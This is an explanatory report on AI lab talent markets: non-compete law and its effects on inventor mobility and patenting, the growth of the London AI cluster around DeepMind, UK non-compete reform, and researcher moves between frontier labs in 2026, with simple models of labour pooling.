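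Measured in logarithms, about 44% of that doubling comes from the rise in Michigan (ln 1.35 ≈ 0.30, out of ln 1.99 ≈ 0.69), and the rest from the fall elsewhere. The fall is harder to interpret because California, one of the comparison states, had a fast-growing technology industry. That growth would have attracted inventors from Michigan and kept Californian inventors at home, which could produce some of the same pattern without any change in the law. However, Marx and his co-authors report that the result didn't depend on any one industry, and that they didn't find the same effect in placebo tests, where there was no such change in the law.

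The effect was strongest among inventors who worked with many others and whose patents had the most influence. That makes sense, because such people have more to lose from a year out of their field and are more likely to get offers from other states. They are also the people a lab would most want to keep.

A non-compete can have this effect without a court case. The authors happened to meet an engineer who had worked for an internet search company in New York and had an offer from a competitor with an office nearby. His employer threatened to sue but never did, and the competitor moved the job to its California office. He said the non-compete "is the only reason I'm working in California today."

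The New York employer still lost the engineer to the rival it was worried about, and the non-compete's only effect was to move him to California.

### Patents across the country

Michigan is one state, and its law changed four decades ago. Johnson and his co-authors studied every change in how easily firms could enforce non-competes in the fifty states and the District of Columbia between 1991 and 2014. Most came from precedent-setting court decisions, and some made enforcement harder.

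When non-competes became easier to enforce in a state by the average amount, the state's patents fell by 16% to 18%, with each patent weighted by how often later patents cited it. The effect grew over time and lasted at least ten years. Johnson and colleagues compare the drop to the effect of moving a computer scientist from a cluster at the 75th percentile of size to one at the median. That comparison uses Moretti's elasticity, so the problems Wiebe found affect it, but they don't affect the 16% to 18% estimate.

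Johnson and colleagues found that when non-competes became easier to enforce, listed companies spent more on research and other intangible investment but produced fewer patents. Higher spending makes sense if non-competes reduce the risk that employees will take their training and the company's secrets to a rival. But the companies seem to have lost more than they gained from keeping their staff.

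The most likely reason is that less know-how moved between firms. Inventors changed jobs less often, and people founded fewer companies. Patenting fell most in the technologies where job changes fell most. The effect was also twice as large for patents that cited another American firm's work as for patents that didn't, as one would expect if people were carrying ideas between firms.

Two findings count against the idea that patenting fell because companies kept more inventions secret once their staff were less likely to leave. Patenting also fell in drugs and medical devices, where firms patent nearly everything because rivals can copy a product by studying it. And companies didn't report using trade secrets more.

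Their estimates also suggest that inventions did not merely move to other states. If they had, a technology concentrated in states with stricter enforcement would have lost no patents nationally. Instead, the estimates imply that if every state tightened enforcement by an average amount, patenting in a typical technology would fall by 23%, compared with 18.4% within a single state that tightened alone.

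These results are better evidence about job mobility than anything in the previous section, but I would not apply the percentages to an AI lab. The average legal change in the data was much smaller than the difference between California and a state that enforces non-competes strictly, and nobody knows whether larger changes have proportionally larger effects. Frontier labs also patent little of what they know.

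### Other ways to hold on to staff

Jonathan Barnett and Ted Sichelman, two law professors, argued in 2020 that this explanation overstates the effect of non-competes. They said engineers along Route 128 also changed jobs and founded spin-offs in the 1970s and 1980s, although Massachusetts enforced non-competes. In their view, Silicon Valley pulled ahead mostly because the personal computer replaced the minicomputers that Boston's firms made, and Boston later recovered, especially in biotechnology. They also thought the existing studies were too weak to justify banning non-competes.

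They also argue that Californian companies can restrain staff without non-competes, by offering pay that depends on staying or by suing for theft of trade secrets. When the engineer Anthony Levandowski left Google's self-driving car project and Uber bought his start-up, Google sued Uber, which settled for about $245 million. Arbitrators separately awarded Google $127 million against Levandowski. Hearing of a few such cases would make most engineers careful about how they leave.

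Recent suits over AI companies' staff suggest that trade-secret claims have limits. Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that it had poached employees to get confidential information, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 because xAI pointed to eight people who had left for OpenAI at about the same time but didn't point to any misconduct by OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). xAI tried again and lost for good in June. Lin reasoned that asking a new hire to talk about past work isn't the same as encouraging theft (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026)).

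Apple's suit against OpenAI, filed in July 2026, alleges that OpenAI encouraged applicants to study confidential material before interviews and to bring hardware prototypes to "show-and-tell" sessions, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI replied that it has no interest in other companies' trade secrets. The dispute is about devices, not model training, but it shows what the law permits when a company hires from a rival. Mark Lemley of Stanford Law School said in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026) that hiring hundreds of Apple's employees is legal in California, but taking and using its confidential documents would not be. OpenAI has since accused a former employee of taking files on an unreleased AI product to Apple, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*.

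A trade-secret suit is therefore a reasonable defence against someone who copies files, but a poor one against someone who remembers which experiments failed, because the old employer would have to find out what that person said and prove that it was a secret. A non-compete avoids this problem, since anyone can see where a former employee now works. Changes in non-compete law affected job moves in Michigan and in the national data, which they would hardly have done if trade-secret suits were a close substitute. Barnett and Sichelman are probably right that non-compete law doesn't explain Silicon Valley by itself, but their argument that firms have other tools is less convincing as a reason to think the law unimportant.

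### What a lab would gain and lose in an enforcing state

A San Francisco lab that moved its researchers to Florida could bind new hires far more tightly than it can now. Since July 2025, Florida has presumed that a non-compete is enforceable if it meets certain notice and income requirements, and its courts must order a worker who breaks one to stop, as Foley & Lardner's *51 Imperfect Solutions to Noncompete Law* explains. The lab could still recruit from labs in California, whose staff would be free to leave. The move looks very attractive for a lab that believes it is ahead, because it could learn from its rivals' researchers while stopping rivals from learning from its own.

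But recruits can see this too. A researcher with offers from San Francisco and Miami would have to consider what happens if the Miami job goes badly. They might have to spend a year away from frontier research, which is a long time, because nearly every suitable employer would be a competitor. Jasjit Singh, who co-wrote the emigration study, suggested in INSEAD Knowledge that people who value the freedom to switch jobs may avoid regions where non-competes are common. The lab could offer more money, but it would need to offer the most to the people with the best alternatives.

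The lab could also promise not to use non-competes. That would reassure its recruits, but other local employers could still bind their own staff, so hiring from them would be harder than it is in the Bay Area. The lab would also give up the one advantage the new state's law offered.

Existing staff have Californian contracts with no non-compete that a court would enforce, so the lab would have to ask them to sign a new one while also asking them to move. Some would refuse, and they could stay in San Francisco and work for someone else. The same freedom made the threat by OpenAI's staff to leave for Microsoft in 2023 credible.

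A lab that moved only its researchers might not escape California's law. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, the judge in the Nevada case read the 2024 law as aimed at employers based in California. On that reading, a lab that kept its headquarters in San Francisco could still face claims from researchers in Miami, especially any who had worked in California or who moved back. No court seems to have decided a case quite like this.

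A lab could still move, and it might accept harder hiring in exchange for better secrecy. A frontier cluster grew up in London even though English courts will enforce a reasonable non-compete.

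## DeepMind in London: how the second cluster formed

When Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, few companies were trying to build general AI. By 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had staff in or near DeepMind's part of London, and dozens of start-ups wanted to be there.

### Why DeepMind started in London and stayed

Hassabis grew up in London and earned a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London (UCL). He met Legg at UCL's Gatsby Unit, a research group that studies how brains and machines learn. Peter Thiel, an early investor, would have preferred the company to be in Silicon Valley. In interviews, Hassabis has said he chose London mainly because British universities trained many strong scientists who had few ambitious technical jobs nearby outside finance, and because distance from Silicon Valley made it easier to stick with long-term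 research.

The first reason is that DeepMind gained from a city with many suitable workers and few rival employers, which is nearly the opposite of labour pooling. It didn't have to outbid Google for a Cambridge graduate who wanted to stay in Britain. A lab that moved today might look for a similar place, but the advantage would last only until competitors noticed it.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. DeepMind had fewer than 100 staff, so Google could have tried to move them all to California, but Hassabis wanted to stay in London and Google agreed. Later that year Google bought two Oxford start-ups, Dark Blue Labs and Vision Factory, and their seven researchers joined DeepMind. Three of them were professors who kept part-time posts at Oxford, which would have been hard to do from California.

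The universities still matter to the cluster. The law firm CMS attributes London's position partly to the steady supply of graduates from Oxford, Cambridge, Imperial College and UCL. David Silver, one of DeepMind's best-known researchers, also taught a course at UCL on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

In 2016 DeepMind moved to King's Cross, a former red-light district next to two large railway stations. Founders there can reach Cambridge in 45 minutes to recruit, or Paris in about two hours, according to 24matins' *King's Cross* (2026). On 24 November 2026 Google announced a plan to buy 6 Pancras Square, one of its King's Cross offices (Alessi, *We're expanding our London home in King's Cross*, 2026). The plan suggests that Google doesn't expect to leave soon, though it could later sell the building.

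### The employers that followed

Geraint Rees, a vice-provost at UCL, said the London cluster grew because researchers and companies understood the value of being close together, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Plots Major London Expansion*. No government agency planned it, and it grew slowly. Meta strengthened its London AI research in 2018 by hiring the team behind Bloomsbury AI, a start-up with roots at UCL. OpenAI and Anthropic opened their first London offices only in 2023, thirteen years after DeepMind began.

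Former DeepMind staff have added to the cluster by founding their own companies. The largest is Ineffable Intelligence, which Silver left DeepMind to found (Kahn, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, 2026). It raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round, at a valuation of $5.1 billion.

DeepMind no longer dominates the job market as it once did. In 2022–23 it accounted for 49% of research and advanced-engineering hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but by 2025–26 its share was only 18.6%, according to Zeki Data figures in Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026). DeepMind may not have hired fewer people, since its rivals were growing quickly. The figures also cover a region much larger than London, and one of the main gainers, Mistral AI, is based in Paris.

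Neither OpenAI, with about 30 researchers in London, nor Anthropic, with around 60 in safety research alone, has announced a target for how many it wants there. What both have announced is office space:

| Lab | New London office | Room for | London staff, April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | about 158,500 sq ft, One Triton Square | 800 | over 200 |
| OpenAI | 88,500 to 95,500 sq ft, King's Cross | 544 | about 200 |

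The figures for Anthropic's floor space and the larger figure for OpenAI's come from Koopman (2026), *AI firms double London office space as tech boom fuels property demand*. The smaller figure for OpenAI's comes from Osborne Clarke (2026), the law firm that advised OpenAI on its lease. If both labs filled their offices and kept the same mix of staff, Anthropic would have about 240 safety researchers in London and OpenAI about 80 researchers of all kinds. That would be a serious research presence, but much smaller than DeepMind's.

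AI firms took more than 700,000 square feet of London offices in the first half of 2026, over twice their total for 2025, according to Koopman's account of a report by the property company JLL. Anthropic and OpenAI account for more than a third of that space. JLL also attributes "as much as a third" of central London lettings in the second quarter to AI firms. That is hard to reconcile with the half-year figure, because a third of the quarter's 2.6 million square feet would be about 870,000.

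A separate count shows the same acceleration. AI firms signed leases for 130,000 square feet in 2024, 211,000 in 2025 and 565,000 in the first four months of 2026, according to *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* (Constantin, 2026). Over a longer period, from the start of 2025 to mid-2026, big technology companies took a more modest 7% of the space let in London, according to figures from the property firm Knight Frank cited by NDTV.

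Office space shows where the companies expect to hire, but it is a poor measure of research because the same buildings hold sales and support staff, and some desks will stay empty for years. London has attracted 86 foreign investment projects in AI since 2025, compared with 28 for Paris, which ranks second in Europe.

OpenAI's plans for Britain also suggest that a lab can dislike a country's rules and still want its researchers. The company announced the office for 544 people just after it paused its British data centre project, blaming energy costs and an unfavourable regulatory environment, RTÉ reported. *Anthropic expands in London as it looks beyond Pentagon dispute* (Shehadi, 2026) adds that future copyright law was one of OpenAI's concerns.

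### What local start-ups pay

The newcomers have made hiring in London more expensive for the companies already there. Constantin describes American labs as "colonising" the city and bidding up pay for the people that British start-ups need. When Anthropic opened in London, it advertised a machine-learning research engineering job at £260,000 to £630,000, while the London average for the role was £102,000, according to 24matins. Mark Chen of OpenAI told reporters that its offers would be "very competitive" with DeepMind's. Senior AI engineers at Google in Britain can earn well over £1 million in total, according to pay data that City AM cites.

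Office space in King's Cross is also scarce. Only 0.9% of conventional office space is vacant, and rents for the best offices rose 18% in three years. One venture capital fund reportedly won a deal by helping a founder find an office there.

These complaints are good evidence that demand has outrun supply, but weaker evidence that the American labs have harmed London's start-ups overall, because the labs also train people who may later join or found local companies. Latent Labs, whose founder came from DeepMind, told 24matins that its London office was growing faster than its San Francisco one. The video company Synthesia avoids some of the competition by hiring elsewhere, and two-thirds of its engineers work remotely, from as far away as Slovenia and Portugal.

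High pay makes it hard for start-ups to hire engineers from large labs. Even when an engineer accepts an offer, the lab may be able to delay the move for months.

### Non-competes and garden leave

English courts treat a non-compete as an unlawful restraint of trade unless it protects a legitimate business interest and is reasonable in scope, length and area, as Ward Hadaway's *Restrictive covenants and reform* explains. A judge can delete words from an excessive clause but won't rewrite it, so an employer that asks for too much may be left with no enforceable non-compete.

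Non-competes are nonetheless common. About five million British workers, or 26% of the workforce, have one, and government data suggest that 71% of the clauses last longer than three months, according to Irwin Mitchell's *Is the government going to ban non-compete clauses?*.

Garden leave is a separate restriction that also delays a move to a rival. A worker who resigns remains employed on full pay until the notice period ends, but the employer tells them to stay at home, and they can't start another job while still employed. A non-compete begins when employment ends, and English law doesn't require the employer to pay the worker while it lasts. A contract with six months' notice and a further six-month non-compete could therefore keep someone from joining a rival for a year, though many contracts subtract time on garden leave from the non-compete.

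In April 2025 Business Insider reported, citing former employees, that DeepMind was using paid non-competes to keep some of its British staff from joining rivals for up to a year. People who worked on Gemini, Google's main family of models, typically faced six months, and some senior researchers faced the full year. Nando de Freitas, one of the Oxford professors who had joined in 2014, was by then at Microsoft. He wrote publicly that DeepMind staff contacted him every week in despair over their notice periods and non-competes. Google said that its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used non-competes selectively.

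These reports don't show how many people DeepMind kept waiting, or whether a court would have enforced a full year's wait. But a researcher who is paid to wait has little reason to risk a lawsuit. The main drawback for the researcher is the time away from frontier work, which is what the lab is paying for.

The delay probably hurts start-ups more than it hurts OpenAI or Anthropic. A large lab can sign a researcher now and wait, while a start-up with eighteen months of funding may not be able to.

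British governments have considered reform for a decade. The Conservatives looked at non-competes in 2016, consulted on them in 2020, and in 2023 promised a cap of three months, but they didn't enact it before they lost the 2024 election, as Lewis Silkin (2025) recounts. Their proposal expressly left garden leave alone. The Labour government published a new set of options in November 2025, including:

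- a ban on all non-competes in employment contracts, as in California;
- a ban only for workers paid less than a threshold, perhaps £125,140 a year;
- a ban below the threshold and a cap above it, perhaps of three months.

The second option would not help most of the AI researchers whom the labs compete to hire, because the lowest salary in Anthropic's advertisement was more than twice the suggested threshold. The third would limit their non-competes to three months. Britain's competition regulator, the CMA (2026), supported the third option as a balanced approach.

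In September 2026 Inherent Labs, a start-up founded by former DeepMind staff, published an open letter, signed by 20 founders, calling for an end to non-competes, long notice periods and garden leave. British start-ups and investors believe California's law on non-competes puts them at a competitive disadvantage, according to a Ukrainian news report on the letter, *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції, що розлютили ШІ стартапи* (Сизов, 2026).

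On 9 October Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised to legislate on non-compete clauses, saying some companies had gone "too far" (James, *Non-compete clauses which ‘trap’ workers to be prevented under new law*, 2026). Some coverage, such as Tech.eu's *UK to ban non-compete clauses, marking boon for startup and scaleups* (2026), called this a ban, but Littler's *UK Government Promises Reform of Non-Compete Clauses* describes it as a promise to restrict them. Finance and consulting lobby groups quickly asked for reform instead of abolition (Ingham, *City warns Burnham against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely*, 2026). The Budget later that month didn't make the plan much clearer (Law360, *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*).

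Even a complete ban on non-competes might change less than the founders hope. Ward-Brennan (2026) argues in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory* that firms would use garden leave more. Northridge Law's *Proposals for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* likewise describes longer notice periods as the obvious alternative for employers. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, has said that the government will look at notice periods too. If it leaves them unchanged, DeepMind could probably still keep a senior researcher from joining a rival for several months, if it was willing to pay them.

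### What London says about the Californian explanation

London is a clear counterexample to the strongest possible version of Gilson's argument, that a technology cluster needs a ban on non-competes. DeepMind grew there for more than a decade under a law that let it bind its staff with non-competes, and other labs still opened nearby.

The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that a cluster can form without a ban on non-competes but will produce fewer rivals, because people find it harder to leave and start them. London fits this reasonably well. For years it had one dominant lab, and that lab's main competitors there now are branches of companies founded in California. In San Francisco, the group that left OpenAI to found Anthropic had no non-competes to delay them. But San Francisco also had far more venture capital, and Google's money may have given DeepMind's researchers less reason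 to leave, so London alone isn't enough to tell which of these mattered most.

The late economist Steven Klepper offered another explanation for clusters. He argued that carmaking in Detroit and chipmaking in Silicon Valley grew largely because a few very good firms produced spin-offs, whose founders usually stayed near their old employers. If he was right, a cluster can begin in a place that at first had no great advantage, because the founders of one successful company happened to live there. DeepMind may have been that company in London, although most of its prominent spin-offs are too young to judge. Non-compete law would still matter, because these agreements can discourage spin-offs, and both California and Michigan banned them while these clusters were growing.

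British restraints, though enforceable, also have a limited effect. A rich employer can tolerate a year's paid delay before a new hire starts. DeepMind's share of regional hiring fell sharply while these restraints were available to it, so they didn't keep competitors out of the market.

London's history is mildly encouraging for a lab thinking of moving, because it suggests the lab could build a strong research centre in a place that enforces non-competes. But the cluster grew slowly. DeepMind had good universities nearby, a rich owner from 2014 and little local competition for staff, yet the two leading American start-ups didn't open offices in London until thirteen years after DeepMind was founded.

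### Britain's approach to Anthropic in 2026

In early 2026 Anthropic had an unusually strong reason to consider another country. It had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. In March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated it a "supply chain risk", which limits how other military suppliers can work with it. According to Shehadi, no company had received that designation before.

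Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, inviting the company to expand in the city. Officials at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology drew up proposals that included a larger London office and a dual listing, which would have put Anthropic's shares on the London stock exchange as well as an American one. The prime minister's office supported the work, according to City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash*. Officials planned to present the proposals when Amodei visited in late May.

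Anthropic announced its London office for 800 people on 16 April, well before that visit. Companies usually need months to find and lease an office of that size, so Anthropic had probably begun its search before the dispute became public. Rowan Wilkinson of the think tank Chatham House told Shehadi that the dispute may have sped up the expansion, but Anthropic would probably have expanded in London within a few years anyway. Anthropic cited the supply of AI talent and British institutions that understand AI safety as reasons. One of these institutions is the government's AI Security Institute, which tests Anthropic's models.

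The new office gave Anthropic room to hire, but the company announced no transfer of researchers from San Francisco, where it kept its headquarters. Even when full, the office would hold only about 15% of Anthropic's September headcount. In November, Anthropic was preparing to list on Nasdaq and had appointed a platform to offer shares to British investors, according to Law360's *Anthropic Taps RetailBook For UK Shares Offer As Part Of IPO*. This offer was much less than the London listing British officials had wanted.

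Anthropic challenged the designation in court. In October it asked a full federal appeals court to reconsider a 2–1 ruling (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

Some kinds of government pressure might make a lab move. A rule against training certain models in the United States would give a lab more to gain by leaving than the Pentagon's label gave Anthropic. The label restricted Anthropic's business with military suppliers, and moving researchers to London would not have removed it.

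London also offered less independence from Washington than the invitation implied. In June the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models. Britain asked for an exemption, but American officials said there was "zero chance" of one (Stan, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*, 2026).

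## Departures from Google DeepMind in 2026: how researchers move between labs

In one week of June 2026, Google DeepMind lost two of its best-known researchers to rivals. Noam Shazeer, who had helped lead work on Gemini, left for OpenAI. Two days later, John Jumper announced he was going to Anthropic. Jumper had shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Demis Hassabis for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

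How easily a lab could relocate depends partly on whether researchers who change employers also change cities. If they usually stay where they live, moving with the lab would mean giving up a local job market they use, though offering a better job might be enough if they are willing to cross an ocean for one.

### The moves of summer 2026

Jumper had spent nearly nine years at DeepMind, according to Singh's *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic*. The Next Web's *Two more Gemini researchers are leaving Google for Anthropic* (2026) reports that Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had worked with him on AlphaFold and later on Gemini, were planning to follow him to Anthropic within days. All three worked in London, according to Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026), but where they work now is less clear. Anthropic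 has researchers in both London and San Francisco, and it had not disclosed Jumper's new role when Lacsina covered the move in *The AI talent war just escalated*.

Press reports don't give Shazeer's city either. Google, OpenAI and his former start-up, Character.AI, all have their main offices in the Bay Area, so he may not have moved house.

In August, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, also left to found a start-up, Discovery Loop, with three colleagues, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. Alphabet helped fund it, according to The Week's *Google* (2026). At about the same time, Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines, a San Francisco start-up she had co-founded. Days later, The Information reported that she was rejoining OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

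In the table, "probably" marks a city inferred from where the companies are.

| Researcher | From | To | City before | City after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noam Shazeer | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | probably the Bay Area | probably the Bay Area |
| John Jumper | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | London | unknown |
| Jonas Adler | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | London | unknown |
| Alexander Pritzel | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | London | unknown |
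| Jeff Dean | Google DeepMind | Discovery Loop | Bay Area | unknown |
| Lilian Weng | Thinking Machines | OpenAI | probably San Francisco | probably San Francisco |
| David Silver | Google DeepMind | Ineffable Intelligence | London | London |

Silver's is the only move with a clear answer. He stayed in London, although the money he raised would presumably have let him start his company almost anywhere. Kahn (2026) reports that by September the company had six more co-founders, including the former DeepMind researchers Lasse Espeholt and Wojciech Czarnecki. Less than two weeks earlier, Nolan had described Czarnecki as chief technology officer of a different company, Fundamental.

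### Why they left

Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that people left because rivals were offering a lot of cash, morale was low, and people were frustrated that Google had fallen behind. OpenAI and Anthropic could also offer shares before listing on the stock market. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, resigned in June because Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini for any lawful purpose.

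Some researchers also missed the freedom to publish. Carlini (2025) wrote in *Career Update* that he joined Google Brain in 2018 because it was the best place to do research in an open environment. He left for Anthropic seven years later. By April 2025 DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some generative AI papers. Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff, thinks the tighter rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to researchers.

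None of these reasons is about where to live. Perhaps researchers don't care much about location, or they rarely need to think about it because the labs they would consider have offices in the same places.

Some London staff worry about where decisions are made. In August, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who works at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, took over day-to-day control of DeepMind from Hassabis. Three engineers told Nolan that power was shifting from London to Mountain View. Google disputed this and said that Hassabis and much of the lab's leadership would stay in London. If the engineers are right, a lab can move decisions about research to another city without moving the researchers.

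People also tend to leave in groups, as Adler and Pritzel did after Jumper. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that one or two important hires can help a lab recruit others, and that a prominent departure can set off more. So if a lab announced a move and a few respected researchers refused to go, their teams might stay behind with them.

### How many people stay at each lab

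The best-known retention figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm whose software tracks more than 650 million professionals. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, SignalFire measured the share of employees hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still at the same company two years later. If the same proportion leaves each year, the annual departure rate r satisfies the equation in which (1 − r)² equals the share who stayed.

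| Company | Still there after two years | Implied departures per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% |

These figures cover all kinds of employees. The next edition of the report, SignalFire (2026), doesn't update them, but it puts attrition among engineers at twelve large technology companies at about 9%. If that is an annual rate, Anthropic and DeepMind were not losing people unusually fast.

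SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor (Fortune, 2025). The ratio doesn't show how many people moved, so 11 to 1 could mean 11 people or several hundred. DeepMind also had many more employees who could leave than Anthropic did. SignalFire's researchers said some imbalance was to be expected between a fashionable start-up and a large, long-serving team.

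Zeki's data are more recent and cover a more relevant group. In August 2026 Zeki compiled public information on 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies, excluding managers, interns and non-technical staff. Of those who had left DeepMind in the previous twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, Nolan reported. DeepMind was still growing, but it was hiring only about two people for each one who left, down from about twelve in the second quarter of 2023. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta 3.

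A falling ratio can mean that more people are leaving or that the company is hiring fewer. Zeki's growth figures help to separate these. If a company hires R people for each one who leaves, then

departures = growth in headcount / (R − 1)

Since 2022 Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year and OpenAI's by 97%. That implies annual departures of about 7% of the starting headcount at Anthropic (1.52 / 21) and 21% at OpenAI (0.97 / 4.7). These estimates are rough because the growth rates are averages over several years, while the ratios are for 2025. They are fairly close to the 11% and 18% implied by SignalFire's figures, but the two sets of data may draw on many of the same online profiles.

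Zeki found that specialists in language models and multimodal systems (which also handle images or sound) made up 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind and 15.6% of those who joined. Nolan reported this as a net loss, but DeepMind probably gained more of these specialists than it lost. Two people joined for each one who left, which works out to about 31 specialists gained for every 19 lost. The people who left may still have been better than those hired, but the percentages don't measure that.

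Neither company's published figures show how many of the people who changed labs also changed city.

### Meta's offers in 2025

In the summer of 2025, Meta tested how far money could move researchers by trying to recruit people from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Apple for a new unit, Superintelligence Labs. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, often made the offers himself, according to OODA Loop. Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026) lists 41 publicly reported moves between seven labs from January 2025 to August 2026, 24 of them to Meta. Thirteen of the moves to Meta were in June 2025, and they included everyone in OpenAI's three-person Zurich office. Software compiled the list, and its totals have varied between versions, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the exact numbers.

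The reported pay was extremely high, though the figures come mostly from leaks and competitors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, but Meta's chief technology officer suggested this was misleading. The New York Times reported a package of about $250 million over four years for Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher. According to the Wall Street Journal, Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, turned down an offer from Meta that could have been worth $1.5 billion over six years. Meta called that account inaccurate, and Tulloch joined the company a few months later.

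Dario Amodei said Anthropic would not match Meta's offers because that would be unfair to equally talented people Meta hadn't approached. He said his employees were staying anyway. Axios noted that several of Meta's expensive recruits soon left, some for OpenAI.

Meta's headquarters are in Menlo Park, about 30 miles from San Francisco, so a researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic could accept an offer from Meta without moving house. Meta's offers therefore don't show what it would cost to persuade someone to leave the Bay Area, but they do show how much rivals might offer a relocating lab's most valuable people if they would rather stay.

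Some of the people who refused Meta presumably cared more about their colleagues or their employer's aims than about the money, and they might follow a lab they believed in to another city. But they could refuse Meta without moving, so nobody knows how many would have stayed with their lab if that had meant leaving the city.

### What more employers are worth

Labour pooling is easier to understand with numbers. Suppose that job offers vary in quality evenly between 0 and 1, and that a researcher gets one offer from each of n local employers. The chance that a single offer is worse than some value x is x, so the chance that all n are worse is xⁿ. The best offer is therefore better than x with probability 1 − xⁿ, and its average is

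∫₀¹ (1 − xⁿ) dx = 1 − 1/(n + 1) = n/(n + 1)

With one employer the best offer averages 0.5. With four it averages 0.8, and with nine, 0.9.

The same example shows who gets the benefit if quality means how much the researcher's work is worth to each employer and the employers bid against one another. The winner has to pay only slightly more than the second-highest value, which averages (n − 1)/(n + 1).

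| Local employers | Average best match | Average second-best match | Left for the winning employer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Researchers benefit each time another employer arrives, but a lab that is already there may do worse, which fits DeepMind's experience in London. With four employers instead of one, a researcher ends up in a better job, but the lab that hires them keeps less than half as much of the value.

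The benefit to researchers also levels off quickly. Going from one employer to four adds 0.3, while going from four to nine adds only 0.1. A city with four or five good labs could therefore offer a researcher most of what the Bay Area does, at least in this simple model. In practice a researcher needs a suitable team, and labs don't put every team in every office. In April 2026 Anthropic was inviting interest in a research manager post on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) only in San Francisco, so it wasn't a local job for a specialist in London.

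The example so far assumes that people take only local jobs. Suppose instead that they can move for a job, and that moving house is as bad for a researcher as a drop of c in job quality. The researcher's lab moves to a town with no other AI employer, while nine others stay in the old city. At the next job change, the researcher could take whatever the town's one employer offered, which averages 0.5, or move back for the best offer from the nine, which averages 0.9 − c after subtracting the move. Compared with having stayed near the nine, the average loss is at most the smaller of 0.4 and c.

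For a single person who rents a flat, c may be close to zero, in which case the isolated town puts them at almost no disadvantage. For someone with children at school, a partner with a job and a visa tied to an employer, c could easily be more than 0.4. The value of a cluster to its researchers depends on how hard they find it to move house, and nobody seems to have measured this for frontier labs.

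### When a project or a company fails

Having other employers nearby also protects a researcher whose project or company fails. Suppose each employer has a 30% chance of having a suitable vacancy. The researcher's chance of finding nothing is then 70% with one other employer nearby, 24% with four (0.7⁴) and 4% with nine.

Living near nine labs wouldn't help researchers much if investors lost confidence in AI, because every lab might stop hiring at once. But it does protect them if one company fails, so they are more willing to join a risky start-up. Weng, for example, said that being a co-founder was affecting her health and that she wanted a more focused job, and within days she reportedly had one at OpenAI. She was the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year.

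DeepMind's AlphaFold team shows how insurance can also come from inside a large company. The project had largely achieved what it set out to do, as Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* points out, and by July 2026 DeepMind had dissolved the team. Most of the original authors got other work within Alphabet, on projects such as Gemini, enzyme design and nuclear fusion, or at its drug discovery company, Isomorphic Labs, which is also based in London. Almost a quarter had left DeepMind altogether, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*. (Zeki's count is higher, at 13 of the 29 authors of the AlphaFold2 paper, perhaps because it covers a different group of authors or a longer period.)

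If a company as large as Google moved, its staff would keep much of their job security, because people whose projects ended could still transfer to other teams. Staff at a start-up with one main project would not have that option, so they would take a bigger risk by following it to a town with no other labs.

### Where AI workers went from 2010 to 2022

The departures of 2026 involve a few famous people. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers a much larger sample, using about 535 million employment records from Revelio Labs. It identifies AI jobs by searching job titles and descriptions for 213 AI-related terms. It then counts an AI move whenever someone leaves one of these jobs for a different company, with separate counts for the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia.

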